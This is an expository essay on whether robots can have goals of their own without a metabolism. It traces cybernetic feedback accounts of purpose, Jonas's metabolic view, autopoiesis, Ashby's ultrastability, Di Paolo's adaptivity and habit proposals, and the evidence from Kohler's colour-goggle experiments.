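# Can a robot have goals of its own without having to stay alive?

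## What it means for a goal to be a system's own

Philosophers of biology distinguish between extrinsic and intrinsic goals. An extrinsic goal is one that a system serves only because a designer, user or observer assigns it. A knife, for example, is for cutting because people make knives and cut with them. An intrinsic goal arises from the system's own organisation and matters to that system. A plant seems to turn its leaves to the sun for its own sake, whether or not the plant is useful to anyone. Organisms are the standard example of systems with intrinsic goals, and artefacts of systems without them.

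Robots make the contrast harder to apply because they move about, correct their errors and sometimes learn, yet somebody built them for a reason. One influential view ties intrinsic goals to metabolism. On this view, some things are good or bad for an organism because it must keep rebuilding its own body or die, and ordinary robots have no such need. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, has suggested that intrinsic goals could instead come from habits that sustain themselves. Both positions grew out of an older argument about purpose, which began with much simpler devices.

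### Three simple machines

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room and compares it with a set value, such as 20°C. It switches the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer, so the room stays near 20°C even when someone opens a window. The person who turned the dial chose that value. The same device would hold a wine cellar at 12°C just as well, and a freezing room would not harm it.

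A target-seeking torpedo has sensors that detect a ship, for example by its propeller noise, and a mechanism that turns the rudder towards the stronger signal. When the ship swerves, the torpedo follows. This looks much more like pursuit than anything a thermostat does. Still, it is the navy that wants the ship sunk, and the torpedo is destroyed when it explodes.

The third machine comes from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, who used imaginary vehicles to show how little machinery lifelike behaviour needs. One of his vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each rear wheel. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the opposite side. If a lamp stands to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. As it turns, the light on the two sensors evens out and the vehicle drives straight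 at the lamp. This circuit is a sensorimotor loop, in which the system's movements change what it senses, and what it senses changes its movements. If the builder uncrosses the wires, so that each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the vehicle swerves away from lamps.

Observers readily say that the first version likes light and the second fears it. Di Paolo asks why light is nevertheless meaningless to such a vehicle. The wiring suggests it is because reaching the lamp does the vehicle no good and missing it does no harm. If microphones replaced the light sensors, the same circuit would steer the vehicle toward sounds. If the wires were uncrossed, the vehicle would move away from what it used to approach, with no loss to itself. The preference for light therefore exists only in an observer's description.

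*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces the modern form of the contrast between organisms and artefacts to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant thought that both have an intricate order that looks designed, but that organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no artefact he knew of did. He called an organism a "natural purpose", meaning a thing whose parts produce one another, so that each is both a means and an end for the rest. In his example, a tree grows leaves that keep it alive, and it will die if it loses them repeatedly. The wheels of a watch move one another but do not make one another, and a watch does not replace a lost wheel.

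Kant was more cautious than many who later borrowed the idea. He held that people cannot help judging organisms this way, but he did not claim to know that nature contains purposes. Still, his description gives "intrinsic" a meaning that does not depend on anyone's use for the thing. The tree's parts exist because of what the other parts do, and this would be true even if no one ever saw the tree.

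### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to do without any such inner organisation. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, they proposed classifying behaviour only by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its structure and what it is made of. Their article became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

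They start with active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. Active behaviour is purposeful when one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because it heads for no particular final state. They call purposeful behaviour teleological, the traditional word for what happens for the sake of an end, when it is controlled by negative feedback. Signals from the goal then reach the object while it acts, and the remaining error determines its next move. A homing torpedo behaves this way, as does a cat that runs to where the mouse is about to be, though the cat also predicts. A snake's strike is not teleological in this sense because it is over before any correction could reach the muscles.

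Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because reaching a goal is part of how it performs. People may use a gun for a purpose, by contrast, but they can just as well fire it at random. Their definition doesn't consider whether the goal matters to the torpedo, so a goal they call intrinsic can still be extrinsic in the sense defined above.

Di Paolo reads the article as claiming that negative feedback is sufficient for purpose, but the article's wording is less consistent. At one point the three authors write that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", which makes feedback necessary and is hard to reconcile with the snake. Near the end they make teleological behaviour synonymous with behaviour controlled by negative feedback. That makes feedback sufficient, but only by definition, and a critic can ask whether the definition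 still captures what people mean by a purpose.

The proposal had two attractions. First, it avoided the problem that had given teleology a bad name, which was that it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. The torpedo changes course because of its present error. Second, the account treats animals and machines alike, and the article supports this with an example. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in coordinating movement, tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings from side to side in growing arcs until the water spills. A light-seeking machine that badly overshoots its target also swings in growing arcs, because each overshoot causes a larger correction in the opposite direction.

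Let *x* be the position of the hand, *x\** the position of the mouth and *k* the strength of the correction. With instant feedback, d*x*/d*t* = *k*(*x\** − *x*), and the hand moves smoothly to the mouth. If the feedback is delayed by a time τ, the equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *k*(*x\** − *x*(*t* − τ)). The hand still settles if *k*τ is below π/2 (about 1.57), but above that it swings back and forth more and more widely. The same equation therefore describes both the steady hand and the tremor, as the cyberneticians wanted.

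Critics soon found cases that fitted the definitions of purpose but not the concept. The philosopher Richard Taylor, whose objections Nahas recounts, pointed out that under these definitions a roulette wheel becomes purposeful if someone adds a weight to it, and so does a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January, because each ends in a specific final condition. These examples are a bigger problem for the broad definition of purpose than for the feedback account, since neither the wheel nor the clock corrects an error. Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted the weighted wheel in a later reply, as a case of passive purposeful behaviour.

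Taylor's other, deeper objection is that people can seek things that do not exist. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, and no signals can come from a cup that does not exist. A defender can reply that the target need only exist inside the searcher, as a stored value like the number on a thermostat's dial. That reply is sensible, but it means purpose is no longer defined by outward behaviour alone, and it leaves open who or what put the value there.

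### Jonas's two replies

The philosopher Hans Jonas made that question central in a critique of cybernetics from the early 1950s. He first replies that feedback explains how a system reaches an end state, but doesn't show that the end belongs to anyone. When a pilot steers a ship, the purpose of the voyage belongs to the pilot, and nobody thinks it belongs to the pilot and the rudder jointly. If an automatic steering device replaces the pilot, then on the cybernetic account the whole assembly of sensors, rudder and connections has become purposeful. Jonas objects that the device only takes over the pilot's movements, and that nothing in the assembly wants to get somewhere, as the pilot did.

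Jonas also rejects the claim that the pilot's own purpose was only feedback between eyes and hands. Keeping a steady course is a means to some further end. If the pilot is following orders, that end belongs to a commander, whose purposes also need explaining. Jonas thinks this chain of explanation stops only at a being with concerns of its own, and that the simplest such concern is a living thing's effort to stay alive.

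The second reply is about failure and uses the cyberneticians' own example of a patient with a tremor. The man is trying to drink and does not manage it. He may steady his elbow on the table or ask for a straw, because he is thirsty and the first method did not work. The overshooting machine behaves similarly from the outside, but it fails only relative to the specification of an engineer who wanted something else. The equation above is equally accurate on both sides of π/2, and growing swings are what a system with that delay and gain produces. According to Nahas, Jonas concludes that the cybernetic account has no room for failing to reach a goal. The historian and philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem made a related point about illness, arguing that there is sickness because people feel sick, and that doctors find out about it afterwards.

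The torpedo's error signal measures the distance to the target, but it cannot itself be the standard of failure, because whether a large distance is bad depends on how the builder has connected it. If one connection were reversed, the same reading would drive the torpedo away from ships. The patient's thirst cannot so easily be made to work in reverse.

The second reply is more useful because it points to a standard of success that belongs to the system, which the feedback account lacks. The first relies on the intuition that a pilot has purposes and a steering device has none, which is the point in dispute. Jonas defended this intuition by arguing that people recognise purpose in other organisms because they know it from their own experience as living bodies. A reader who doubts that private experience is evidence about an amoeba will want an account of the organism that an outside observer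 could check.

### Terms for systems that keep themselves going

Biologists and cognitive scientists have since used the term viability for the range of conditions in which a system can continue to exist as the system it is. A human body stays viable at a core temperature of 37°C but does not survive long at 45°C. This limit is a fact about the body that no one had to choose, so viability is an obvious candidate for the missing standard.

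Many things have limits of that sort but do nothing to stay within them. A block of ice melts above 0°C, but in a freezer it can last for years without any activity of its own. A process or system is precarious if it stops existing unless its own activity keeps it going. A candle flame is precarious. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, which burns and produces more heat. If the burning stops, the flame can't restart itself.

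The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making", for the organisation of a system that continuously produces its own components and boundary. Their model is the living cell, in which chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting substances together so that the reactions can continue. This is close to Kant's natural purpose, restated as a claim about chemistry. A candle flame is not autopoietic, because it doesn't make a boundary or its own wax.

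Operational closure is more general. It describes a network of processes in which each depends on others in the network and helps to sustain them. The heart and lungs of a mammal are part of one such network. The heart drives blood through the lungs, and the lungs supply the oxygen that the heart muscle needs to keep beating. Neither organ builds the other, so this kind of dependence doesn't require anything like the cell's self-production. A closed network can still depend on its surroundings, as a mammal does for air and food.

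The difference between these last two terms matters for robots because no ordinary robot makes its own parts. If intrinsic goals require autopoiesis, ordinary robots can't have them. If another kind of precarious, operationally closed network is enough, a robot made of bought components might still have such goals, provided that something in the way it behaves has to keep itself going.

### Ashby's ultrastable system

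W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cybernetician, had already connected behaviour to viability through a mechanism that doesn't require autopoiesis. In *Design for a brain*, Ashby (1960) set out to explain how an animal comes to behave in ways that help it survive without being told which ways those are. He used the term "essential variable" for a quantity, such as blood sugar or body temperature, that must stay within bounds for the system to survive. His mechanism, ultrastability, is a system's capacity to change the parameters that produce its behaviour until its essential variables return within bounds.

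A kitten beside a fire shows how this works.

1. The kitten and its surroundings form a sensorimotor loop. The strengths of connections in its nervous system are the parameters, and they fix how it responds to the sight and warmth of the fire.
2. What the kitten does in that loop affects its essential variables. If it walks up to the embers, the temperature of its skin rises.
3. While every essential variable stays within bounds, the parameters keep their values and the kitten goes on behaving as before.
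4. When an essential variable crosses a bound, the parameters jump to new values. The jump is blind, and nothing picks out values that are likely to help.
5. The kitten now responds to the fire differently. If this brings its skin temperature back within bounds, the jumping stops and the new behaviour stays. If not, the parameters jump again.

The system has two feedback loops. The first runs between the animal and its environment and operates all the time. The state *x* of animal and environment together follows d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *p*), with the parameters *p* held constant. The second loop runs from the environment through the essential variables to the parameters, and it acts only when an essential variable *E*(*x*) leaves its permitted interval. The system then draws a new *p* at random and continues. A thermostat has only the first loop. It can switch the heating on and off, but if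 someone wires it backwards, it will heat a hot room indefinitely.

Ashby built a machine on this principle, the homeostat, from four connected electrical units, each with a movable vane. When a unit's output was off balance, it stepped through a table of random feedback settings until the vanes came to rest (British Library, 2016). Each unit had 25 settings, which gives 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby considered the machine's return to equilibrium equivalent to the brain's capacity for learning, and took it as evidence that random change can produce apparently purposeful results. He recognised that random search becomes hopelessly slow as the number of parameters grows. He therefore supposed that the parts of a large system adapt more or less separately, so that a success in one part survives while the others are still searching.

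An ultrastable system comes closer than the torpedo to meeting Jonas's point about failure, because there is a condition it must escape and it alters itself until it does. The kitten's bounds reflect what its tissues can stand, but Ashby chose the homeostat's bounds, and a vane stuck at the end of its range would not have damaged the machine. The homeostat corrects itself as an animal does, but its survival doesn't depend on doing so, so its goal remains extrinsic.

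Critics have also doubted whether fixed bounds accurately describe an organism. Nahas draws this objection from Canguilhem and from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology. Ashby had compared an animal's essential variables to the dials that a ship's crew must keep within range. For Simondon, an organism uses stability, and sometimes gives it up, in order to develop. A tadpole, for example, could not become a frog if it kept every variable constant. The objection suggests that an organism helps determine what it adapts to, though it does not refute ultrastability as an account of how behaviour adapts.

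### Three questions about one goal

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether the system behaves as if it had a goal, whether anyone intended that goal, and whether the goal matters to the system.

Feedback largely answers the question about behaviour, and the thermostat, the torpedo and Braitenberg's vehicle all meet its criterion. That question concerns patterns an observer can record, and answering it tells us little about the other two questions. For example, the patient with the tremor might become completely paralysed and still want his glass of water.

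Whether someone intended a goal is a question about its history, and the answer doesn't settle whether the goal is intrinsic to the system. If a pile of parts fell off a shelf and happened to form a working light-seeking vehicle, it would behave exactly like the one Braitenberg described. Nobody would have meant it to seek anything, but light would be just as meaningless to it as to the designed vehicle. Breeders have shaped sheepdogs over many generations to herd, for reasons that had to do with wool and mutton, yet herding matters to the dogs themselves. A sheepdog kept away from sheep will herd children and grow restless without work.

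The sheepdog example weakens the common argument that a robot's goals must belong to its designers because the designers put them there. The fact that a robot has a designer settles only the question about intention. It is harder to say what makes herding matter to the dog, and whether anything similar could be true of a machine that has no body to keep alive.

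## The view that goals come from having to stay alive

For Hans Jonas, herding can matter to a sheepdog because the dog has to work at staying alive. A torpedo is still a torpedo after years in its rack, but a dog that stops breathing and digesting soon ceases to exist as a dog. Jonas based his account of purpose on this difference, and that account remains the main argument for denying that ordinary robots have intrinsic goals.

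### From metabolism to concern

The account starts with metabolism, the chemical activity by which an organism takes in matter, turns it into its own parts and gets rid of waste. Food becomes part of the animal that eats it, whereas a car takes in petrol and gives off waste without the petrol ever becoming part of the engine. Human red blood cells, for example, last about 120 days, so the bone marrow has to keep making new ones. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) explains Jonas's view that an organism's form persists while its matter is continually replaced, and that a body has died once it is only a fixed collection of matter.

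Jonas's argument has four steps.

1. An organism persists only by renewing its matter. A bacterium has to keep taking in nutrients and building molecules from them, and it exists only as long as it does this.
2. This activity can fail. The nutrients may run out, or a poison may stop the chemistry.
3. The organism therefore has a stake in its own continuation. Jonas calls this stake "concern".
4. Things can therefore be good or bad for the organism. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it keeps the activity going, and the poison is bad because it ends it.

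Jonas contrasts organisms with feedback mechanisms, which exist whether they are running or at rest. A household can switch its thermostat off in spring and on again in autumn without harming it. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, describe an organism's existence as "being by doing", since it has to act to exist.

This gives Jonas the standard of failure that he found missing from cybernetics. The argument also doesn't depend on where the organism came from. If chemists built a living bacterium from scratch for their own purposes, it would still starve without sugar, and sugar would still be good for it. On this argument, whether a goal matters to the system doesn't depend on whether someone intended it, as the sheepdog example suggested.

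Biology supports the claims about renewal and failure, but it is harder to show that something that can fail has a stake in not failing. Jonas relies here on experience. People know from hunger and fear that their own existence matters to them, and he thinks they can recognise the same concern in simpler organisms because all organisms are related. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher are sympathetic to Jonas, but in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind* (2007) they admit that current scientific tools cannot demonstrate this inner side of life, and that no argument will convince readers who do not find such concern in themselves.

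Finding experience in oneself is different from finding it in a bacterium. A more modest reading of Jonas drops the claim about experience and keeps only the claim that some conditions allow the bacterium to continue living and others do not. An observer can check this, but philosophers dispute whether it is enough to make anything good or bad.

### Needful freedom

Jonas calls the condition of a metabolising organism "needful freedom". An organism is free in the sense that it does not depend on any particular piece of matter. A dog can replace the carbon atoms in its muscles and remain the same dog. But the dog always needs suitable matter and energy from outside, and it dies if the supply stops. Both the freedom and the need come from metabolism, so an organism can't have one without the other.

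Jonas uses "freedom" to mean that an organism's form isn't fixed by the matter it happens to contain, not that a bacterium makes choices. A robot can also survive a change of parts if a technician fits a new wheel, but the robot didn't bring about the exchange and would have been no worse off if the old wheel had lasted forever. An organism has to keep replacing its matter to stay alive.

Jonas also uses the idea to explain why animals seem to have more elaborate purposes than plants. A plant feeds where it stands, but an animal often has to travel to its food, so it must perceive the food from a distance and keep pursuing it before getting any benefit. Di Paolo and colleagues describe a series of such steps, in which more and more comes between an urge and its satisfaction. Each step exposes the organism to new ways of failing, but also allows more things to matter to it. A wolf can desire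 a deer across a valley, whereas nothing that far away can matter to a bacterium.

### Survival as the source of value

A candle flame seems to be a problem for the argument. It also persists by renewing its matter and can go out, yet few people would say it has a stake in burning. If Jonas's first two steps are enough to establish concern, the flame has it too.

Weber and Varela restate Jonas's argument in terms of autopoiesis, which lets them distinguish a bacterium from a flame. A bacterium is autopoietic, but a flame is not, because it makes no boundary of its own. Weber and Varela object to treating autopoiesis as just another example of self-organisation because they think that it produces an individual and that only an individual can have a concern for itself.

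Weber and Varela then derive two kinds of purpose from self-production. The basic one is that the organism maintains its own identity. The second follows from the first, because an organism that has to maintain itself must respond to its surroundings according to how they affect that task. Sucrose, for example, becomes food only when a bacterium swims toward it and uses it to keep going. Weber and Varela therefore distinguish the organism's environment, which is the physical influences that reach it, from its world, which is those influences as they bear on its continued existence. Later writers call this way of evaluating the surroundings sense-making.

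On this account, survival is therefore the source of every other value. Weber and Varela call an organism's "Yes!" to its own continued existence the "mother-value of all values". Attraction and avoidance come directly from it, and more complex preferences develop from those. Kant held only that people must judge organisms as if they had purposes, but Weber and Varela claim that organisms really do have them.

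The theory fits single cells best. A dog consists of autopoietic cells, but Weber and Varela do not regard the whole dog as a second, larger autopoietic unit, because an animal's body isn't organised the way a cell is. They say that the animal inherits its autonomy and capacity for sense-making through its nervous system, and they refer to other works for the details. That leaves a good deal to explain about how a sheepdog's interest in sheep could arise from the kind of need a bacterium has for sugar.

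Autopoiesis improves the argument because a biochemist can check whether a system produces its own boundary. It is less clear that producing a boundary gives the system any concern for its own survival. Weber and Varela acknowledge that biochemists can describe the metabolism and the membrane entirely from the outside, and that most do, but they maintain that self-production still creates a point of view. A critic could accept all the biochemistry and deny this.

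### What autopoiesis leaves out

In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency* (2005), Di Paolo accepted that autopoiesis gives a way of talking about intrinsic purpose, but argued that it could not yet explain sense-making because it is all or nothing. A bacterium in rich broth and one that will starve in an hour are both autopoietic. Autopoiesis alone can distinguish being alive from being dead, but it can't explain why one way of being alive is better than another.

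A simple model shows the gap. Suppose a bacterium has an energy reserve *E* and dies when *E* reaches zero. It uses energy at a rate *c* and takes it in at a rate *u*(*s*), which rises with the sugar concentration *s*. Then

d*E*/d*t* = *u*(*s*) − *c*.

Suppose the bacterium's reserve is 100 units and it uses 2 units a minute. Where sugar is scarce, it takes in 1 unit a minute, so it loses 1 unit a minute and has 100 minutes to live. Where sugar is plentiful, it takes in 3 units a minute and the reserve grows. An observer can see that the second place is better. But for those 100 minutes the bacterium is autopoietic in either place, and the definition of autopoiesis doesn't require it to respond to the difference.

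A cell might survive a shortage through luck or sturdiness. If it has a large reserve, it can drift through an area with little food without registering the shortage. Di Paolo and colleagues call such a cell robust, but they don't think robustness amounts to sense-making.

Di Paolo's solution was to add a requirement he called adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is drifting towards the limit of its viability and to act against the drift. The system must behave differently when its condition is getting worse than when it is getting better, and the difference must help it turn back before it reaches the limit. In the model, it must respond to a falling reserve while *E* is still above zero, in a way that tends to make d*E*/d*t* positive again.

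Adaptivity is more demanding than Ashby's ultrastability. Ashby's kitten changes its behaviour only after an essential variable has crossed a bound, and it does so by blind trial and error. An adaptive system responds to whether it is moving towards or away from a bound, before it crosses it. It can therefore distinguish better conditions from worse ones, whereas an autopoietic system without adaptivity has only the distinction between being alive and being dead.

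The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, for example, swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. While it swims, it compares the present concentration of certain nutrients with the concentration a few seconds earlier, using its receptors, and it tumbles less often if the concentration is rising. It has no map and cannot steer straight for the nutrients, but its runs toward them last longer than the others, so on average it moves up the gradient. In the model, this takes it from where its reserve is falling to where the reserve is growing.

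Di Paolo and colleagues count such swimming as the most basic form of agency because the bacterium acts on its relation to the environment. Other organisms are adaptive without agency. Di Paolo and colleagues mention a sulphur bacterium in marine sediments that survives a lack of oxygen by changing its internal organisation.

However, the swimming bacterium's receptors detect certain molecules, not the size of its reserve. Di Paolo and colleagues say that a bacterium would swim up a gradient of saccharine as it would a gradient of sugar, although saccharine does not nourish it. They treat this as a sign that the bacterium gives meaning to something with no immediate connection to its metabolism.

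The example helps the metabolic view because a bacterium that chases saccharine is making a mistake by its own standard. But it also shows how much the steering mechanism alone resembles Braitenberg's vehicle, which would drive just as readily toward a useless lamp. Unlike the vehicle, which can circle its lamp until somebody switches it off, a bacterium that keeps chasing saccharine will starve, and its receptors will break down with the rest of it.

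### Hunger signals and emotion modules

If organisms value things because they have needs, an engineer might try giving a robot needs too. Roboticists often do this with a value system, a component that signals which outcomes count as good or bad. The cognitive scientist Domenico Parisi, for example, described a robot with two extra inputs that represent hunger and thirst and influence whether it looks for food or water.

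Kismet, an expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s, is a more elaborate case. It has internal variables called drives, including one for social contact, and each has a preferred range. When people ignore Kismet, its social drive leaves that range, and the robot makes an expression that people read as sadness. When they crowd it, it turns away. Both responses help regulate how much attention it gets, and visitors found them convincing.

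Froese and Ziemke accept that Parisi's inputs help to produce the robot's behaviour. But they argue that saying the robot drinks because it wants to avoid thirst is at best a metaphor. The input is another number on the way from the sensors to the motors, and it means "thirst" only to someone who knows how it is labelled. The same would apply to Kismet's loneliness. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, still hold that engineers have had difficulty making artificial agents sensitive to what is relevant in a given context.

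One can test whether the label fits by reversing the signal. Suppose Parisi's robot approaches food when its hunger input is high. If a programmer changes a plus sign to a minus, the robot will avoid food when it is "hungry", and nothing in the robot will make the new behavior wrong. One could also make Kismet smile when people ignore it and look miserable when they come back. Supporters of the metabolic view argue that animals are different because no one can train an animal to treat a threat to its existence as a reward.

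Di Paolo and colleagues object in a similar way to the idea that evolution built values into animals' genes. If a gene for "food is good" created that value, then a mutation could create the value "poison is good", and poison would be good for the mutant even as it killed it. They find this absurd, since poison is bad because of what it does to the organism. It could become good only for an organism that thrived on it, and for that organism it would be food.

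Something harmful to a body can become good for it, but the body has to change; relabeling the thing as good isn't enough. Di Paolo and colleagues describe a patient who takes increasing doses of a drug until he can survive an amount that would kill most people. By then his metabolism depends on the drug, and he would die without it.

They also report a simulation in which a value signal loses its meaning. Rohde and Di Paolo used artificial evolution, which selects and varies controllers over many generations, to produce a two-wheeled robot that drives to a light. The robot had two on-off light sensors and a small neural network. Three of the neurons produced a value signal meant to show how well the robot was approaching the light. The signal was surprisingly accurate, but it rose with activity in the left sensor and fell with activity in the right one, which seems to make little sense as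 a measure of success.

As the robot approached the light, its left sensor always detected it, while its right sensor detected it only on and off. Once the robot arrived, it circled the light in a way that activated only the left sensor. More activity in the left sensor and less in the right was therefore a sign of success in a robot that moved this way.

The researchers then let the connections between the sensors and motors change to maximise the value signal, as a learning system would. The robot's driving soon got worse, and it ended up avoiding the light in a wide circle, which maximised the signal because it also kept the left sensor on and the right one off. What the signal meant had depended on the behaviour it was supposed to evaluate, so it changed when the behaviour did.

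The result is evidence against the assumption that a value signal keeps its meaning while the robot learns from it. It does not rule out all designed value systems, and Di Paolo and colleagues point out that such systems work in some robots with a limited range of behaviour and rigid wiring. But the reversal argument would apply even to a signal that kept its meaning, because a programmer could still change its sign.

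### Animals that choose what harms them

The claim that animals can't be trained to treat a threat as a reward seems to be wrong, at least as stated. In the 1960s the psychologist Aryeh Routtenberg gave hungry rats a limited time each day to press one lever for food and another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some chose the stimulation so consistently that they ate too little to survive. People do something comparable when they smoke.

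A defender might reply that stimulation and nicotine act on reward mechanisms that evolved because they helped animals survive. That is probably true, but explaining how the reversal happens doesn't show that it can't happen. Di Paolo and colleagues likewise write that metabolism may help to explain addiction, but that smoking is not about survival in the way that breathing is. For this reason they disagree with Weber, who in a later work seems to derive everything of value to an organism from metabolism.

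The claim about animals is more plausible if we separate what an animal seeks from what is good for it. Training, addiction or an electrode can change what a rat seeks, but they can't make starvation good for the rat, because starvation destroys it whatever it prefers. The poison argument established the same point.

But the same distinction applies to the robot. Suppose its hunger input tracks a real battery. If a programmer reverses the input's sign, the robot will avoid its charger and the battery will run down, but the robot will still need a charged battery to run. In both the rat and the robot, one can reverse what it pursues without reversing the effect of getting it. The difference is that a starved rat is dead for good, while someone can recharge the robot a week later and find it unharmed.

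The reversal argument therefore depends on Jonas's point about precariousness and adds less to it than it seems to. It shows that a signal isn't enough to give a robot a need. But it would be much weaker against a machine that would be permanently destroyed if it failed to look after itself, even if the machine's designer had written all its preferences.

### A gap in the argument

Froese and Ziemke believe that an organism's meaningful perspective is grounded in its precarious metabolism, but they concede that this main step in the metabolic view does not strictly follow from the argument. They add that it also does not explain why there is anything it is like to be an organism. A person could accept without contradiction that a bacterium must keep rebuilding itself or die, and still deny that anything matters to it.

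They propose judging the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. The claim does well in some respects, since it treats bacteria and people within one framework and explains why a thermostat's set point seems arbitrary when an animal's need for water does not. But coherence is weaker support than proof, and judging by it means comparing theories. A different account of intrinsic goals might be just as coherent and apply to more systems.

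Froese and Ziemke also leave open whether metabolism is the only way of existing by doing. The question matters to them in practice because they go on to propose principles for designing such systems and think that a fully metabolising robot may be impossible to build. Di Paolo and colleagues define a situation's value as the extent to which it affects the viability of a precarious process that sustains itself and generates an identity. Metabolism is the clearest example of such a process, but their definition allows for others.

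## Di Paolo's proposal: conserving a way of life instead of a life

Di Paolo proposes the habit as another such process. In this debate, a habit is a pattern of behaviour that sustains itself by shaping the bodily or neural structures that produce it. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, argues that people and animals often act to conserve a way of life, meaning the habits they have built up, even when their lives are in no danger. If he is right, a robot might have something of its own to conserve without a metabolism.

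The paper revises a chapter that Di Paolo published in 2003, and it can draw on his work on adaptivity from two years after that chapter. Di Paolo argues that a cognitive system gets its identity from autonomy, which he defines as operational closure. He then describes agency as a system's regulation of its encounters with the environment according to norms, and asks whether habits might be autonomous identities beyond the organism that has them.

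### What survival leaves open

Oystercatchers, a family of wading birds, open mussels in more than one way. Some hammer a hole in the shell, while others stab the bill between the two halves and cut the muscle that holds them shut. Each bird tends to stick to one technique. Suppose both techniques bring in the same amount of food for the same effort and risk. The bird's metabolism then requires it to open mussels, but not to hammer them.

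Di Paolo's argument begins with this kind of gap. An animal must eat to survive, but it may have several equally good ways of getting food, so the need to survive doesn't fully determine how it lives. Di Paolo therefore adds "daughter-values" to Weber and Varela's "mother-value" of staying alive. Daughter-values belong to a particular way of living and can't be worked out from the need to survive.

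Underdetermination alone does not show that daughter-values exist. If hammering and stabbing would keep the bird alive equally well, chance might determine which one it does, and the bird might have no stake in hammering. Di Paolo needs the stronger claim that an animal will defend its established way of doing things against an alternative that would keep it alive just as well.

A supporter of the metabolic view can also doubt that the alternatives are ever equally good for survival. A bird that has hammered for years is good at it and would lose food while learning to stab, so sticking to hammering helps it survive. To answer this, Di Paolo needs a case in which someone defends an established way of doing things without any survival benefit. He finds one in an experiment on colour vision.

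### Kohler's coloured goggles

From the 1930s, the psychologist Theodor Erismann and his student Ivo Kohler ran experiments at the University of Innsbruck in which people wore distorting spectacles for weeks and sometimes months. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017) traces the history of this work. Some spectacles used mirrors to turn the wearer's view upside down, and others used prisms to bend straight lines. Erismann called his approach the method of systematic disturbance. Kohler used it to study how perception becomes organised and stays organised by correcting itself. A similar question interested Di Paolo half a century later.

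One pair of spectacles had lenses that were half blue and half yellow. If the blue half is on the left, a white wall looks blue when the wearer's eyes turn left and yellow when they turn right. Anyone who puts on yellow ski goggles soon stops noticing the yellow, because the eyes become less sensitive to a tint that never changes. With the split lenses, the centre of the retina receives blue light at one moment and yellow light at the next, so this loss of sensitivity can't fully explain what happens. To cancel the tints, the visual system has to make a different correction for each direction of gaze.

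Kohler reported that after wearing the spectacles for a time, people saw colours more or less normally wherever they looked. When they took the spectacles off, they saw the opposite tints for a while, again depending on the direction of their gaze.

The tints had not put anyone in danger. The wearers could still find food and cross the road, and their blood sugar and body temperature stayed within bounds. Ashby's ultrastability therefore can't explain why their vision changed. Adaptivity can't either, because the wearers were not drifting towards the limit of their viability. Yet their vision changed in a way that restored how things had looked before.

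Di Paolo asks what norm guided this adaptation if not survival. He answers that the spectacles disrupted the wearers' habits of looking and seeing, and the changes in their vision conserved those habits. An entry Erismann wrote in September 1933, while wearing prism spectacles, gives some idea of what such adaptation may be like. Sachse and colleagues report that he noted the images still changed as he moved, but that "my relation to the world is constant and secure".

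### How good the evidence is

Kohler's result is less secure than it might seem from Di Paolo's argument. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, discuss the two-coloured spectacles sympathetically, because their own theory ties what people see to how their sensations change as they move. But they warn that Kohler described the results only informally, which makes them hard to evaluate.

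Two studies from 1965 had already tried and failed to find the colour after-effects, as Hay and Pick (1966) point out in *Comment on "Adaptation of humans to colored split-field glasses"*. Celeste McCollough, who carried out one of the studies, also showed how Kohler's test procedure might have produced the effects he reported. Hay and Pick had themselves found that prism spectacles have after-effects that depend on gaze, and they offered a reason why prisms and coloured lenses might differ. Eye movements normally help to keep an image steady when the head turns. Prisms disrupt this, so the visual system can adapt by adjusting a link that it already has. Eye movements can't remove the colour of a lens, so the visual system would have to create an entirely new link between gaze and colour, and Hay and Pick doubted that it could.

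The evidence for the colour effect has since improved. In 2006 Bompas and O'Regan reported adaptation to split blue and yellow goggles. *Implications of the color rotation study for sensorimotor enactivism* treats this result as support for the sensorimotor theory of colour. Bompas and O'Regan also found a similar effect on a computer screen. Because O'Regan helped devise the theory, a replication by other researchers is especially useful.

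Richters and Eskew (2009) ran such an experiment in *Quantifying the effect of natural and arbitrary sensorimotor contingencies on chromatic judgments*. Fifteen observers looked left and then right, or the reverse, at two yellowish spots and judged whether the second was redder or greener than the first. They then spent 400 trials comparing the shapes of two spots, with the left one always red and the right one always green. When they returned to judging colours, their vision had begun to compensate for this pairing, so spots looked slightly greener after a leftward eye movement and slightly redder after a rightward one.

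The average shift was about 0.4 of the standard deviation of an observer's judgements, or roughly twice the smallest red-green difference that practised observers can detect in small spots. Richters and Eskew consider this remarkably large for 40 minutes of exposure. It is still much smaller than the shift Kohler's wearers reported. In another experiment, high and low tones replaced the eye movements, and the observers showed no such compensation. This suggests that movement matters, at least in this task, as Di Paolo's argument requires.

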